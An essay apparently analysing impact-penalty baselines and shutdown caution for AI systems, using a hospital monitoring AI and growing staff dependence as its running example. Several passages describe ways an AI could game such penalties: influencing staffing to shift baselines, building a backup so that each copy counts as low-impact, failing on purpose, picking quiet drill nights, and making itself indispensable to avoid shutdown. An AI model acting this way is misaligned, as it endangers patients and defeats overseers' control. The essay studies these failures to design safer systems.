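The argument is strongest against an impact penalty that uses the stepwise baseline with a symmetric measure, the combination that did best in Turner and colleagues' grid-world tests. Once people depend on the AI, this penalty discourages it from continuing safely but does not penalize it for withdrawing abruptly.

With a stepwise baseline and a loss-only measure, only the objection about withdrawal remains. The AI can continue without penalty, but it can also leave without penalty, or do its work almost as badly as if it had left. A designer could prevent this through the task reward, for example by deducting points for every missed emergency, but the protection would then come from the reward, and the designer would need to foresee the harm.

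The argument about stopping does not refute the initial inaction baseline when it is used with a symmetric measure, because the ward's AI loses 4 points if it stops abruptly. The objections to this combination are that it discourages improvement and can reward a harmful reversal, and neither objection depends on the AI stopping.

With a loss-only measure, initial inaction gives the most sensible penalties on the ward: 0 for running properly, 1 for an orderly handback and 4 for an abrupt stop. The argument does not work against this combination if the baseline begins before people depend on any such system, the AI can predict how they will cope without it, and the deviation measure counts what they lose. The first condition becomes harder to meet each time one AI replaces another.

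## Replacing inaction with expected behaviour, human reactions or an orderly handback

A hospital on its third monitoring AI may have nobody left who remembers running the ward without one, so measuring the newest AI's impact against the ward as it ran before AI takes a lot of guesswork. If the baseline is an AI that suddenly stops acting, an abrupt stop counts as having no impact. Designers could measure impact against a baseline other than inaction.

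Researchers have suggested three such baselines: what people expected the AI to do, what a simpler but competent policy would do, and what would happen if the AI always passed the decision to a human. Two more were constructed for the ward example rather than taken from a particular paper. One includes people's reactions, and the other is an orderly handback.

On that ward, staff miss 1 emergency a night while the AI runs properly, 3 after an orderly handback and 6 after an abrupt stop. Let b be the number they miss in the reference state. With a symmetric measure and a penalty weight of 1, the AI loses |1 − b| points for running properly and |6 − b| for stopping abruptly, so the penalty for stopping is larger only if b is below 3.5. A loss-only measure penalizes an abrupt stop whenever b is below 6, and penalizes proper running only if the reference ward misses no emergencies. Under either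 measure, the state that replaces the no-op has to be one in which the ward misses fewer emergencies than it does after an abrupt stop.

### What people expected the AI to do

Rohin Shah suggested this baseline in an online exchange with Victoria Krakovna about what people mean when they say something had an impact on them. Krakovna had called stepwise inaction the natural choice. Shah thought the natural choice, if there is one, is to compare what an agent does with what people expected it to do. The two baselines agree when somebody treads on your foot or steals your wallet, because you didn't expect them to do either.

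Stepwise inaction and expected behaviour give different results when used as baselines for traffic. Shah pointed out that stepwise inaction compares normal traffic with a road on which all the other drivers have fallen unconscious. On that road there are accidents everywhere and you are stuck in an enormous jam, so the other drivers have a huge impact on you just by continuing to drive. If you compare their driving with what you expected, ordinary driving has roughly no impact, while a driver who lost consciousness and caused a crash would have a large one.

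Krakovna agreed that the stepwise form had problems. She said she should have called inaction in general the natural choice, and that under initial inaction the other driver never left the garage. Shah replied that the start of an episode is an obvious place to begin such a baseline in reinforcement learning, but a person's life has no equivalent, and he expected AI research to stop relying on episodes eventually. He also argued that in a baseline where nobody else ever leaves the garage, the roads are always empty, so you would constantly feel the impact of not being able to drive at 120 miles an hour.

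Krakovna also objected to Shah's baseline. It is a counterfactual too, since somebody has to model how the world would have unfolded if everything had gone as expected. It requires a lot of subjective information from people, which may be hard to get. And a person may not have a single expectation, because they can be surprised by someone's behaviour and still think it was predictable from the past.

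Shah accepted most of this. He saw no clear way to code the baseline and had offered it as a prediction of what people would call impactful. He had no strong opinion about which baseline a penalty should use to prevent catastrophes, though he still thought the driving example counted against stepwise inaction.

If a designer still uses expected behaviour as the penalty baseline, it works well at first on the ward. The designer could take the expectations from the service contract, a survey of the nurses or the AI's own model of what the nurses believe. Staff expect the AI to work tonight, so b is 1. With a symmetric measure, the AI loses nothing for running properly, 4 points for running so badly that staff miss 5 emergencies, and 5 points for stopping abruptly. Stepwise inaction reverses the order of these three options.

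But expectations can change faster than people's ability to cope. Suppose the AI announces at six in the evening that it will stop at midnight. By midnight everyone expects it to stop, so b is 6 and stopping carries no penalty, though nobody has had time to restore a single round. An AI that stops every Friday avoids the penalty without an announcement, because people come to expect it. The designer could instead use the expectations that staff held a month earlier, but that amounts to adding a notice period to the baseline.

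Using expected behaviour as the baseline also favours whatever arrangement people are used to. If the AI notices that the nurses are losing practice and begins an unrequested but orderly handback, staff miss 3 emergencies a night instead of the expected 1. The AI loses 2 points a night for this and would have lost none by carrying on. An AI that has worked badly since its first day loses no points for continuing, because nobody expects it to do better.

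Krakovna's worry about internal disagreement is more serious for a hospital than for one person. A night nurse may believe that the AI watches every bed, while the manager who signed the contract knows that it leaves out two. If a patient in one of those two beds has an emergency, the lack of an alert surprises the nurse but not the manager, and the designer has to choose whose expectation to use.

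### A simpler policy in place of the no-op

A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation, and the simplest is the no-op, which always does nothing. In the comments on Vika's post, Alexander Turner suggested training a "dumber" policy and using it in the stepwise baseline instead of the no-op. At each step, the agent would compare its own action with what the dumber policy would do. Turner thought this might help encode what should normally happen, and that the agent would then in effect be improving on the dumber policy. He didn't say how to train it, but an earlier or smaller version of the same system might work.

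Lindner and colleagues mention a version for tasks in which doing nothing is dangerous, such as driving. Experts would design a policy they know to be safe, and the agent would use it as its baseline. Lindner and colleagues warn that designing such a policy can take a long time and is not always feasible.

Regulators have written parts of such a policy for cars. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car within its lane while the driver does something else. According to the text on the legal database Lexploria, the minimum distance to the vehicle in front is the car's speed multiplied by a minimum time gap, which depends on the speed. For example, if the minimum gap were 2 seconds at 10 metres per second, the car would stay at least 20 metres behind. If another car cuts in, the system restores the distance at the next opportunity, without braking harshly unless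 there is an emergency.

In the example of the pedestrian at the red light, the agent had no reason to brake once it had pulled away. Using a competent policy, one that stops at red lights, as the reference policy and for the rollouts fixes this. The agent then loses no points for pulling away, because the reference policy would brake in time. When the car reaches the light, the agent loses 10 of the 30 points for reaching point B if it drives on but none if it brakes, so it finishes with all 30 if it waits for the pedestrian.

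On the ward, the substitute could be a fixed alarm that calls a nurse whenever a patient's pulse or oxygen level crosses a threshold. With a symmetric measure, this works only if the alarm, the "dumber" policy, is good enough. If staff would miss 2 emergencies a night with the alarm, the AI loses 1 point for running properly and 4 for stopping abruptly. If they would miss 4, it loses 3 points for running properly and only 2 for stopping abruptly, so stopping abruptly scores better. A loss-only measure ranks the two acceptably in both cases, with no penalty for running properly and a penalty of 4 or 2 points for an abrupt stop.

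Simplicity is not enough to make a good baseline. Marklund and colleagues note that researchers often score agents against one that picks its actions at random. In many environments such an agent has little effect, but in others it could radically change the state of the world and do a lot of harm. On the ward, a random agent would send nurses to the wrong beds all night.

A very good reference policy causes a different problem. Marklund and colleagues discuss a definition of reward hacking by Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues, which compares an agent with a reference policy that the designer chooses. That policy may be relatively good, so an agent can do worse than it without doing harm. If the ward's alarm missed nothing, a working AI that misses 1 emergency would be penalised, even though staff missed 2 before the AI arrived.

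A substitute policy's side effects become part of the reference state. If the alarm wakes every patient once an hour to take a reading, the AI can do the same without penalty, so somebody has to check the policy for such side effects on each ward. Choosing a policy because it is competent also means specifying part of what should happen, which Vika wanted a baseline to avoid.

A competent baseline is also harder to compute. Inaction rollouts need only a partial model of the world that predicts the effect of the no-op in each state. Vika noted, in a discussion of another change to the baseline, that predicting the effects of an agent's policy takes a complete model. The hospital's AI would have to predict which alerts the threshold alarm would send and how each nurse would respond.

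Lindner and colleagues also want to replace the no-op inside the rollout. After the action under consideration, the prediction could follow the agent's current policy. On the ward, the AI would compare "work tonight and carry on" with "do nothing tonight and carry on". Doing nothing tonight would still carry no penalty, because it would still be the baseline.

### Always passing the decision to a human

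An agent can also defer to a person instead of defaulting to the no-op. *New paper* (2019), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes Vanessa Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning. Most guarantees about how much reward a learning agent will miss out on assume either that it can start over after each attempt or that its world contains no traps, which are mistakes it can't recover from. Kosoy dropped both assumptions by letting the agent occasionally delegate an action to an external advisor.

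Marklund and colleagues report that she later proposed a reference value for this setting, namely the expected performance of an agent that always delegates to the human. The 2021 post they cite calls the idea the Hippocratic principle. Informally, an AI shouldn't make things worse than they would be if users handled them on their own. In simplified notation, the condition is:

E[max(0, V_user − V_AI)] ≤ ε

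V_user is how good the outcome would be, from the user's point of view, if the user did everything. V_AI is how good it would be under the AI's policy, and ε is a small allowance. E is the average over all the ways the world might be, as far as the AI knows.

Like a loss-only measure, this condition ignores gains, so a gain in one possible world can't cancel a loss in another. Suppose the AI considers two descriptions of the ward equally likely. With the AI's plan, the ward would miss 4 more emergencies than the staff would alone if the first description is true, and 6 fewer if the second is. On average, the ward would miss 1 fewer emergency with the plan, but the condition counts a loss of (4 + 0) / 2 = 2.

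Whether this baseline accounts for dependence depends on when the AI starts delegating. If the AI had delegated from its first night, the nurses would have kept up their rounds and b would be about 2, as on a ward that never had the AI. If the AI starts delegating tonight, it passes the work to nurses who no longer do rounds, so b is 6 and delegating is the same as stopping abruptly. Kosoy's explanation suggests that delegating starts tonight, because it allows keeping the AI on to be compared with turning it off at any given moment.

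Delegation helps in the driving examples because it hands the driving to a person. If that person is awake and has kept up their driving skills, this is a much safer reference state than the no-op.

To compute the baseline, the AI has to know what the user would do and how it would turn out. In one of Kosoy's example schemes, the AI learns a model of the user's behaviour, and the user keeps reporting how likely they are to succeed if they continue alone. Dependence undermines both sources of information. Nurses who no longer do rounds give the AI no behaviour to learn from, and may report the confidence they had when they last did them. A comment under *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* notes more generally that the scheme requires people to behave well in certain ways, such as estimating their chances of success accurately.

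Delegating now and then could keep people in practice. Suppose the nurses took over one night a week, and this reduced the number of emergencies they miss without the AI from 6 to 3. The ward would miss 2 extra emergencies a week, but an abrupt stop would do much less damage. However, an agent that delegates in order to learn has less reason to delegate once it has learned what it needs, and by then the staff may be just starting to lose practice.

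### Predicting how people will react

Whatever the reference state is, the AI has to predict it, and people change what they do when a system fails. Suppose the AI ignores this when predicting what would happen if it stopped abruptly. It predicts that the nurses would follow tonight's rota, wait for alerts that never come and miss 10 emergencies. On the real ward, somebody notices the silent screen, the nurses start walking round the beds and a manager calls in a colleague, so they miss 6.

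With a symmetric measure, the penalty for running is |1 − 10| = 9 under the model without reactions and |1 − 6| = 5 under the model with them. This difference can decide whether the AI works at all. Suppose the AI earns 10 points for a night on duty and the penalty weight is 1.5. Its expected score for working is then −3.5 under the cruder model, so it stops, and 2.5 under the better one, so it carries on.

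Better prediction does not change the penalty for stopping, because |10 − 10| and |6 − 6| are both zero. To penalise an abrupt withdrawal, the designer needs a different reference state.

People's reactions are also uncertain. The figure of 6 might be an average of nights when somebody notices at once and staff miss 2 emergencies, and nights when nobody notices until morning and they miss 10. If the AI compares its own night with a single predicted one, the penalty depends on which of the two it predicts. Following Armstrong and Levinstein, Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing the probabilities of different outcomes and averaging over disturbances that the AI did not cause. At the time, they knew of no impact penalty that did this.

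#### Restarts and backups

Predicting human reactions realistically can also make an AI's measured impact disappear. If the monitor stopped, the nurses would most likely switch it back on. If they did so within minutes, the ward would be nearly the same as if the AI had kept running. That result seems reasonable for missed emergencies, but the same comparison applies to everything else the AI does. If the AI were about to reorganize the whole ward, it would also do so after being restarted, so it would count the reorganization as no impact.

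This also creates a regress. To predict what the restarted AI would do, the AI has to predict what that AI would compare itself with, which is a ward where the nurses restart it again. The regress ends only when the imagined nurses give up. Armstrong and Levinstein refer to techniques that might make an AI disregard later attempts to turn it on, but leave the details to other work. A simpler fix is to stipulate that people in the reference world rely on their own efforts for a fixed period, perhaps a month. That brings b back to 6, but it describes something the nurses wouldn't actually do.

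Arbital's *Low impact*, an article in an online encyclopedia about AI alignment, describes a similar problem with backups and credits it to Stuart Armstrong. Two AIs share a task, and if either fails to do its part, the other takes over the whole task. Each one reasons that if it did nothing, the other would do almost exactly the same work in its place, so it considers its own impact negligible, even if their combined impact is enormous. An AI could bring this about on purpose by building its own backup during one task, so that both would count as having negligible impact during the next.

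If a second system would take over when the first one stops, patients on the ward are safe, and a baseline should take account of that. But this becomes a problem when both systems rely on the same reasoning. Each predicts that staff will miss 1 emergency if it stops, because the other will still be running. If both stop on the same night, staff miss 6 emergencies, although neither system predicted that stopping would cause any harm.

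Armstrong and Levinstein propose making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist. They call this a patch for one problem and say it does not guarantee that there are no others. They also use this indifference in a thought experiment in which two low-impact AIs aim a laser at an approaching asteroid. One calculates the x-coordinate and the other the y-coordinate, and each is low-impact only on the assumption that the other is switched off. The laser would miss with only one correct coordinate, so each AI can give its answer and still count as low-impact. With both coordinates, the laser hits the asteroid.

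This fails if the AIs can see each other, as two robots might. Each then has to act as if the other were off while seeing that it is on, and Armstrong and Levinstein expect their behaviour to become undefined. Two monitors on one ward would probably have this problem, because each could see the other's alerts.

#### Changing the people

If the penalty depends on how people behave, the AI can reduce the penalty by changing those people. In Arbital's most extreme example, an AI edits its programmers so that they do whatever they would have done if the AI had taken no action. It might also steer them toward tasks that would have less impact, or get them to approve consequences by mistake.

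An AI on a ward would have more ordinary means, such as its staffing advice to the hospital. Its gain from using them would depend on the deviation measure. With a symmetric measure, it loses |1 − b| for running properly, so it benefits if the hospital keeps enough night rounds to bring b down. With a loss-only measure, an AI that does its job poorly benefits from a high b. If it misses 4 emergencies a night on a ward that would miss 2 without it, it loses 2 points. If it persuades the hospital to cut the rounds and b rises from 2 to 6, it loses nothing.

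### An orderly handback as the baseline

The remaining possibility is to compare the AI with a version of itself that hands the work back properly, so b is 3. The penalties are:

| What the AI does | Missed per night | Handback baseline, symmetric | Handback baseline, loss-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps running properly | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Keeps running, lets one extra emergency through | 2 | 1 | 0 |
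| Hands back in an orderly way | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Keeps running, but badly | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Stops abruptly | 6 | 3 | 3 |

An abrupt stop now gets the largest penalty under both measures. The symmetric column is still unsatisfactory, because the AI loses 2 points whether it misses 1 emergency or 5. An AI that misses 1 could bring its penalty down to zero by missing two more each night. With a loss-only measure, the AI loses points only when the ward does worse than it would after a proper handback. That leaves some room for sloppy work, since an AI that misses 3 emergencies incurs no penalty.

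The table describes a night after the handback is complete. A handback takes time, and under a stepwise baseline a new one begins every night. Suppose it takes 28 nights, during which the AI keeps running and staff miss 1 emergency a night. If the penalty covers only tonight, the reference figure is 1, because an AI that began a handback this evening would still be running. The penalty is then zero for running and 5 for stopping abruptly.

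Rollouts restore the figures in the table. If the AI works normally tonight and starts the handback tomorrow, the only change is that the handback finishes a night later. On that night staff miss 1 emergency instead of 3, which accounts for the 2 points in the symmetric column. An abrupt stop differs from the handback by 5 emergencies on each of the first 28 nights, or 140 in all, and then by 3 a night until the staff recover.

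UN Regulation 157 provides an example of an orderly handback from a car to its driver. It came into force in January 2021, and the United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties. According to a summary on MarkLines, an automotive information site, a system that needs to return control issues a transition demand, and the car's displays must immediately suspend anything the driver was using for other activities. If the driver doesn't respond appropriately, the system must be able to stop the car. Drivers can also override the system at any time.

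Amendments dated January 2023 in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h and added provisions on the minimal-risk manoeuvre, which ends the drive as safely as possible when nobody takes over. The reference policy for a car would therefore be to ask the driver to take over, wait for a response and stop if none comes.

A hospital ward has no safe equivalent of a stationary car. If the nurses can't take the work back, stopping is the dangerous option, so the AI has to keep watching as the fallback until they can. The handover is also different, because the regulation is written for a driver who still knows how to drive and only has to pay attention again, while the hospital may need to hire and train people. A prediction of 3 missed emergencies is little help if the hospital has no money for those people.

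The AI could therefore use the comparison to raise the question with people before it acts. Arbital suggests that an impact measure that isn't good enough to govern an AI's behaviour could still alert operators to a plan's largest effects. Lindner and colleagues similarly suggest treating a high penalty as a sign that the designer should give feedback. On the ward, the AI could tell the manager that staff would miss 6 emergencies a night if it stopped now and 3 if it had a month to hand over.

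The handback baseline moves as people's dependence grows, however it is used. Suppose that two years later an orderly handback would leave staff missing 5 emergencies a night, and an abrupt stop would leave them missing 12. With a loss-only measure, the AI would lose 7 points for the abrupt stop and still nothing for the handback. It would also lose nothing for the two years in which both ways of leaving became more dangerous.

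## Charging the AI for creating dependence

By the time an AI on the ward decides whether to stop, it has little influence over how much harm stopping does. Staff miss 6 emergencies a night after an abrupt stop because the hospital cut its night rounds months earlier, and they still miss 3 after an orderly handback. Designers could instead penalize the AI earlier, while people are becoming dependent on it. On this view, an AI does wrong by becoming indispensable, not by continuing a service that people rely on or ending it when they ask.

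*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) gives a formal version of this idea by modeling a shutdown as a sequence of steps. The AI acts, and a person sees some of the results and decides whether to ask for a shutdown. The AI then acts again and either shuts down or keeps running. U measures how well things turn out for the person, with zero as a neutral level. S = 0 means the AI has shut down, along with any other agents it created.

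### What caution adds to obedience

Carey and Everitt call an AI "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions:

- Obedience: if someone asks the AI to shut down, it does so with probability 1. This includes requests that nobody is likely to make.
- Vigilance: the person asks for a shutdown whenever, given what they can see, they would do worse on average by letting the AI continue. The AI has to ensure this, so it can't use threats or hide its mistakes to avoid a request.
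- Caution: shutting the AI down leaves the person at the neutral level or better on average, or E[U with S = 0] ≥ 0.

Caution was added to close a loophole. An AI could obey every request and deceive nobody, yet still avoid shutdown by making people so dependent on it that no sensible person would ask to shut it down.

To see the loophole on the ward, let U be 2 minus the number of emergencies that staff miss in a night. Staff on a ward that never had the AI miss 2, so U is 0 there. Suppose the AI is equally likely to turn out good, in which case staff miss 1 emergency (U = +1), or bad, in which case they miss 5 (U = −3), and the manager can tell which it is. If the nurses have kept up their rounds, switching off the AI gives U = 0. The manager therefore keeps a good AI and switches off a bad one, for an average U of +0.5.

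If the hospital has cut the rounds, stopping abruptly gives −4. A bad AI gives −3, which is still better, so the manager keeps even a bad AI. The average is now (1 − 3) / 2 = −1. The manager was vigilant and the AI would have obeyed, but on average the ward does worse than if the hospital had never bought the system.

Carey and Everitt prove that an AI that meets all three conditions leaves people, on average, at the neutral level of zero or better. A vigilant person asks the AI to stop whenever stopping would be better than continuing, and an obedient AI complies, so the result is on average at least as good as always stopping. Caution guarantees that always stopping is worth zero or more. Without caution, people are guaranteed only the value of stopping, which is −4 on the dependent ward.

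An AI that works out for itself when to shut down also needs to be cautious, for the same reason. Designers can't count on existing methods to make it cautious. One method, utility indifference, gives the AI a compensating reward when someone tells it to shut down, so that it has no reason to seek or avoid the request. Carey and Everitt's result for this method assumes that every policy the AI could follow is already cautious, which isn't true on a ward where the staff can lose their skills.

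The single shutdown decision can also represent one moment in a longer process, where everything the AI did earlier counts as its first action. An AI can therefore pass the caution test on installation day, when stopping gives U = 0, and fail it later as the nurses lose practice.

### Why non-obstruction lets dependence through

Carey and Everitt also examine non-obstruction, a test that Alexander Turner proposed in 2020. It compares how well people could achieve each of a range of possible goals with the AI on and with it off. The AI passes if having it on doesn't leave them worse off for any of those goals. The test covers many goals because people change their minds, and an AI that helps with their current goal might prevent them from pursuing a later one.

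In Carey and Everitt's version of the test, "off" means shutting the AI down after it has acted. They prove that an AI passes for every change of goals that leaves the person vigilant if and only if it is obedient and ensures vigilance. It does not have to be cautious, so it can make itself indispensable and still pass.

The ward's AI passes easily, outperforming shutdown by 5, because U is +1 with the AI on and −4 after an abrupt stop. It still fails caution, because −4 is below zero. The AI passes more easily as the ward comes to depend on it more. If dependence grows until an abrupt stop would leave staff missing 12 emergencies, U after the stop is −10 and the AI outperforms shutdown by 11.

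Turner's own version compares turning the AI on with never turning it on, which makes the test stricter. The ward without the AI has U = 0, so an AI that leaves staff missing 5 emergencies fails at −3. A good AI still passes on the goal of missing few emergencies. But suppose the hospital decides it wants nurses to run the ward by themselves. They would now miss at least 3 emergencies a night, compared with 2 if the hospital had never turned the AI on. The AI has obstructed that goal, and the test will detect this only if someone included the goal in the range.

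### Who sets the neutral level

Caution depends heavily on what zero stands for. Carey and Everitt note that this makes no difference to the mathematics, because anyone can shift a scale of utility until zero marks the level they require. It makes a large difference to whether the ward's AI passes. The table gives U under four choices:

| Neutral level | AI runs properly | After an orderly handback | After an abrupt stop |
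|---|---|---|---|
| Ward with the AI (1 missed) | 0 | −2 | −5 |
| Ward that never had the AI (2 missed) | +1 | −1 | −4 |
| Ward after a handback (3 missed) | +2 | 0 | −3 |
| Ward after an abrupt stop (6 missed) | +5 | +3 | 0 |

A supplier would prefer the last row, where the product's effect on staff skills doesn't count against it, while patients might prefer the first. The second row fits the definition of dependence, but it requires a record of how the ward performed before any AI, which the hospital may no longer have. Somebody other than the supplier should probably set the number before installation, and it should not change afterwards.

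The definition also doesn't specify what period U covers. Suppose the AI has prevented one missed emergency a night for two years, or 730 nights. It then stops abruptly, and staff miss 4 extra emergencies a night for 90 nights before they recover. If U covers the whole period, the total is 730 − 360 = +370 and the AI passes. If U begins on the night of the stop, the total is −360 and it fails. Counting the earlier nights would let an AI use its past benefits to excuse a disastrous exit, even though the patients it helped are not the ones its exit would harm.

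Strict caution is hard for a useful AI to meet if shutdown means an abrupt stop. With the neutral level at 2, the ward's AI fails as soon as a few nurses are so out of practice that staff would miss 2.1 emergencies after a stop. An AI that shuts down immediately would pass, but *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) notes that an agent that seeks its own shutdown is fairly safe and not very useful.

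The condition is easier to meet if shutdown includes a handback. Carey and Everitt say shutdown should ideally end the AI's influence and responsibly return control to the user, and they mention an electricity network as a case where switching the AI off directly may be dangerous. On the ward, a handback takes 28 nights, during which U is +1 a night. U is then −1 a night until the staff recover, so the total is zero or better if they recover within another 28 nights. An AI could also meet the condition by leaving lasting improvements, for example if the hospital used the AI's records to choose which beds to move closer to the nurses.

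Carey and Everitt acknowledge a deeper difficulty with caution, which is defined in terms of what people really value. If designers could write that down, they could tell the AI to maximize it and would have much less need for shutdown requests. Carey and Everitt therefore suggest approximating caution with methods that need less information, including attainable utility. But that measure's original stepwise baseline never penalizes stopping, so a designer who used it would miss the harm that caution is meant to prevent.

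### Charging for growth in dependence

An impact penalty could include dependence more directly. The two schemes below illustrate this for the ward and are not published proposals. Both use the stopping cost, which is how much worse off people would be if the AI stopped now than if they had never had it.

Suppose a ward would miss 2 emergencies a night if the AI stopped abruptly before its first month of service, and one more for each month it had worked, up to 6 after four months. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that staff don't regain their skills within the period being predicted. At the start of each month, the AI compares two inaction rollouts. In one it stops now, and in the other it works for a month and then stops. The charge is the difference in missed emergencies a night between the two rollouts once the AI has stopped in both.

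| Month | Missed per night if the AI stops now | Missed per night if it stops next month | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| 5 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The charges add up to 4, which is the stopping cost of 6 − 2. The rollouts differ because dependence is still growing. If another night of service left the staff's skills unchanged, both predictions would end with the ward in the same state. The charge also leaves out the month when only one of the two predicted wards has the AI, so the AI isn't penalized for the emergencies it prevents.

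The penalty gives the AI a reason to keep the nurses in practice. Suppose the AI earns 1 point for each night on duty, a month has 30 nights, and the nurses keep their skills if they do the rounds without the AI on six of those nights. If the penalty weight is 7, the AI nets 30 − 7 = 23 points in a month when dependence grows and 30 − 6 = 24 in a month with six practice nights. An AI that looks only one month ahead will choose the practice nights.

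An AI that plans for a whole year will let the staff's skills lapse. It is charged four times and then never again, so it nets 360 − 28 = 332 points, compared with 288 if it holds practice nights every month. The weight has to be above 18 before practice is the better choice over a year, and higher still over two. Because the charge applies only while dependence is growing, it deters an AI less the longer the AI expects to stay.

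The designer could instead charge the AI for the whole stopping cost every month. At a weight of 7, the AI would then lose 28 points a month once the ward was fully dependent, so practice nights would be clearly better. But at a weight of 8, it would lose 32 points a month and earn only 30, so it would do better by leaving. It would abandon the ward just when the staff could no longer manage without it, as it did under the stepwise baseline with a symmetric measure. A charge on growth avoids this because leaving doesn't recover the points the AI has already lost. With either charge, the designer still needs a separate penalty for stopping abruptly.

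Refunds would give the AI a reason to reduce dependence that already exists. Without them, an AI that has already been charged gains nothing by repairing the damage, like the agent that had no reason to close the front door. With a refund at the same rate as the charge, the AI would get back 3 of the 4 units if it trained the nurses well enough that they would miss 3 emergencies instead of 6 if it stopped abruptly.

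Relaxing the penalty as dependence grows would reward the AI for creating dependence, though a designer might do it to avoid pushing a vital system off the ward. Suppose the AI loses 4 points a month for the changes it has made, less 1 point for each unit of stopping cost. If it keeps the nurses in practice, it loses 4 points every month, or 48 in a year. If it lets their skills lapse and the stopping cost rises by one unit a month, it loses 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, then nothing, for a total of 10. It therefore loses 38 fewer points by making the staff dependent. An exemption for systems that people can't do without creates the same incentive.

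#### A published objective that rewards unassisted skill

The nearest published relative among recent methods rewards people's skill instead of charging for its loss. Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal State Nudging*, consider systems in which a person and an AI control a vehicle together. Their planner scores each possible short stretch of driving like this:

J = w₁ × (average learnability) + w₂ × (task reward)

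Learnability is an estimate of how much a person can learn from a situation. The planner calculates it from how much better the person would do with help than without it. If help makes little difference, because the situation is too easy or too hard, learnability is low. The planner guides the person toward situations with high learnability and then gives them less help, so they can see the results of their own steering.

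Srivastava and colleagues tested the method in a driving simulator on 60 people, mostly university students. Half drove a racetrack and half practised parallel parking. The researchers split each group among the new method, ordinary blended control and practice without help, then measured how much participants' unassisted driving improved.

On the racetrack, lap times improved about five times as much with the new method as with blended control, and there were fewer than half as many collisions as in unassisted practice. But people who practised unassisted improved their lap times significantly more than either of the other groups. In parking, the statistically strong gains came mostly from starting angles that participants hadn't practised.

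So a system can help people while building their skills, though perhaps more slowly than practice alone would. But the participants were learning something new in sessions of about an hour, which differs from keeping an experienced nurse in practice over two years. Srivastava and colleagues call for longer studies of how well people retain what they learn.

### Abortable plans and practice without the AI

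Designers can also try, from the start, to limit the harm that stopping would cause. They can apply Yudkowsky's idea of an abortable plan, which people can end at any time with very little net impact.

On the ward, this means two years of service followed by a handback should leave staff missing about 2 emergencies a night. The AI's current handback leaves them missing 3 and takes 28 nights, so they miss too many and the handback is too slow. To do better, the hospital would have to prepare before turning the AI on, perhaps by keeping the old rota up to date, retaining enough night staff to fill it, and writing the handback into the supplier's contract.

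Abortability and caution would treat lasting benefits differently. Suppose the AI's records had led the hospital to move some beds, and staff now missed only 1 emergency without the AI. Caution would allow this. Yudkowsky's definition of abortability refers to low impact in either direction, so strictly the AI would have to arrange for the beds to be moved back. Caution is the more sensible requirement for dependence.

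Regular practice without the AI is the most direct way to keep people able to take the work back. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) uses a mathematical model to predict that people who do 20% of their tasks without AI keep most of their capability. The model also predicts that once capability is close to zero, recovery takes longer than institutions usually plan for, which is a reason to start practising before the skills have gone.

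A different model suggests that 20% may be too little. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, rate skill from 0 to 1 and let p be the share of tasks that people delegate to an AI. If p stays fixed, skill settles at:

(1 − p) / (1 − p + Δp)

Here Δ is how quickly unused skill decays, relative to how quickly practice builds it. With 20% of tasks done independently, p is 0.8. At Δ = 2, the value Huang and Vishnoi use in their examples, skill settles at 0.2 / 1.8, or about 0.11. It would settle above one half only if Δ were below 0.25. A hospital can't learn from either model how fast its nurses' skills will fade, so it would need to measure that itself.

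Drills can measure how much a hospital ward depends on the AI. If nurses run the ward without it on some nights, the hospital learns how many emergencies they would miss if the AI stopped. The charge for dependence requires this number, which the AI would otherwise have to guess. The hospital also learns who has the authority to switch the AI off and how long the ward takes to adjust to working without it. The hospital should choose the dates, because an AI that is penalized for poor results could schedule the drills for quiet nights.

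Practising without the AI six nights a month, or 20% of nights, leads to 6 more missed emergencies a month, because staff miss 2 on each of those nights instead of 1. If the AI stopped abruptly for 30 nights, staff who had kept their skills would miss 2 a night instead of 6, or 120 fewer in total. The drills prevent more missed emergencies than they cause if such a stop happens more often than once every 20 months. A safer kind of drill would keep the AI watching silently and let it raise the alarm only when no nurse had responded in time, although nurses who know it is there may not practise as seriously.

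*The enrichment paradox* also predicts that periodic AI failures strengthen human capability, so any penalty for creating dependence could reward the AI for failing deliberately. Suppose that missing one emergency a month kept the nurses alert enough to stop their dependence from growing. With a penalty weight of 7, the AI would save 7 points by deliberately missing that emergency. The task reward would have to deduct more than 7 points for each missed emergency to make announced practice always better for the AI than deliberate failure.

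The hospital could avoid this by not leaving the decision to the AI. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on deskilling and addiction among users of AI assistants, distinguishes soft measures, in which the assistant detects over-reliance and suggests a break, from hard measures, in which somebody enforces a time quota. It argues that hard measures are most likely necessary to protect users. On the ward, a hard measure would be a rota that takes the AI off duty on set nights, regardless of what the AI or the nurses prefer.

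The AI should also report on a schedule how much harm stopping it would cause, so that the hospital knows before anyone proposes a shutdown. If the AI first mentions people's dependence when somebody wants to switch it off, the warning may look self-serving, and a test in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) would count it as avoiding shutdown.

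### The objection that every valuable tool creates dependence

People who have refrigerators stop salting their meat, and towns with piped water let their wells silt up. They would be in trouble if the fridge or the water supply failed, but few would want to go back. If valuable tools generally create dependence, a penalty for creating it is a penalty for being useful, and it will fall most heavily on the best systems.

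The ward figures support this objection. Suppose there is a 1% chance each month that the AI stops abruptly and stays off for 30 nights. Dependence adds 120 missed emergencies to such a stop, or an average of 1.2 a month. The AI prevents 30 a month, so the chance of a stop would have to reach 25% a month before the expected loss cancelled out the benefit. At 1%, even the six practice nights cause more missed emergencies than they prevent.

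A charge can take this into account because it discourages dependence without forbidding it. The designer can set the weight of the charge according to how likely an abrupt stop is and how much harm it would do, and the AI can still help whenever the benefit outweighs the charge. Strict caution is more vulnerable to the objection because it rules out any help that would cause harm if it stopped, however unlikely the stop and however large the benefit.

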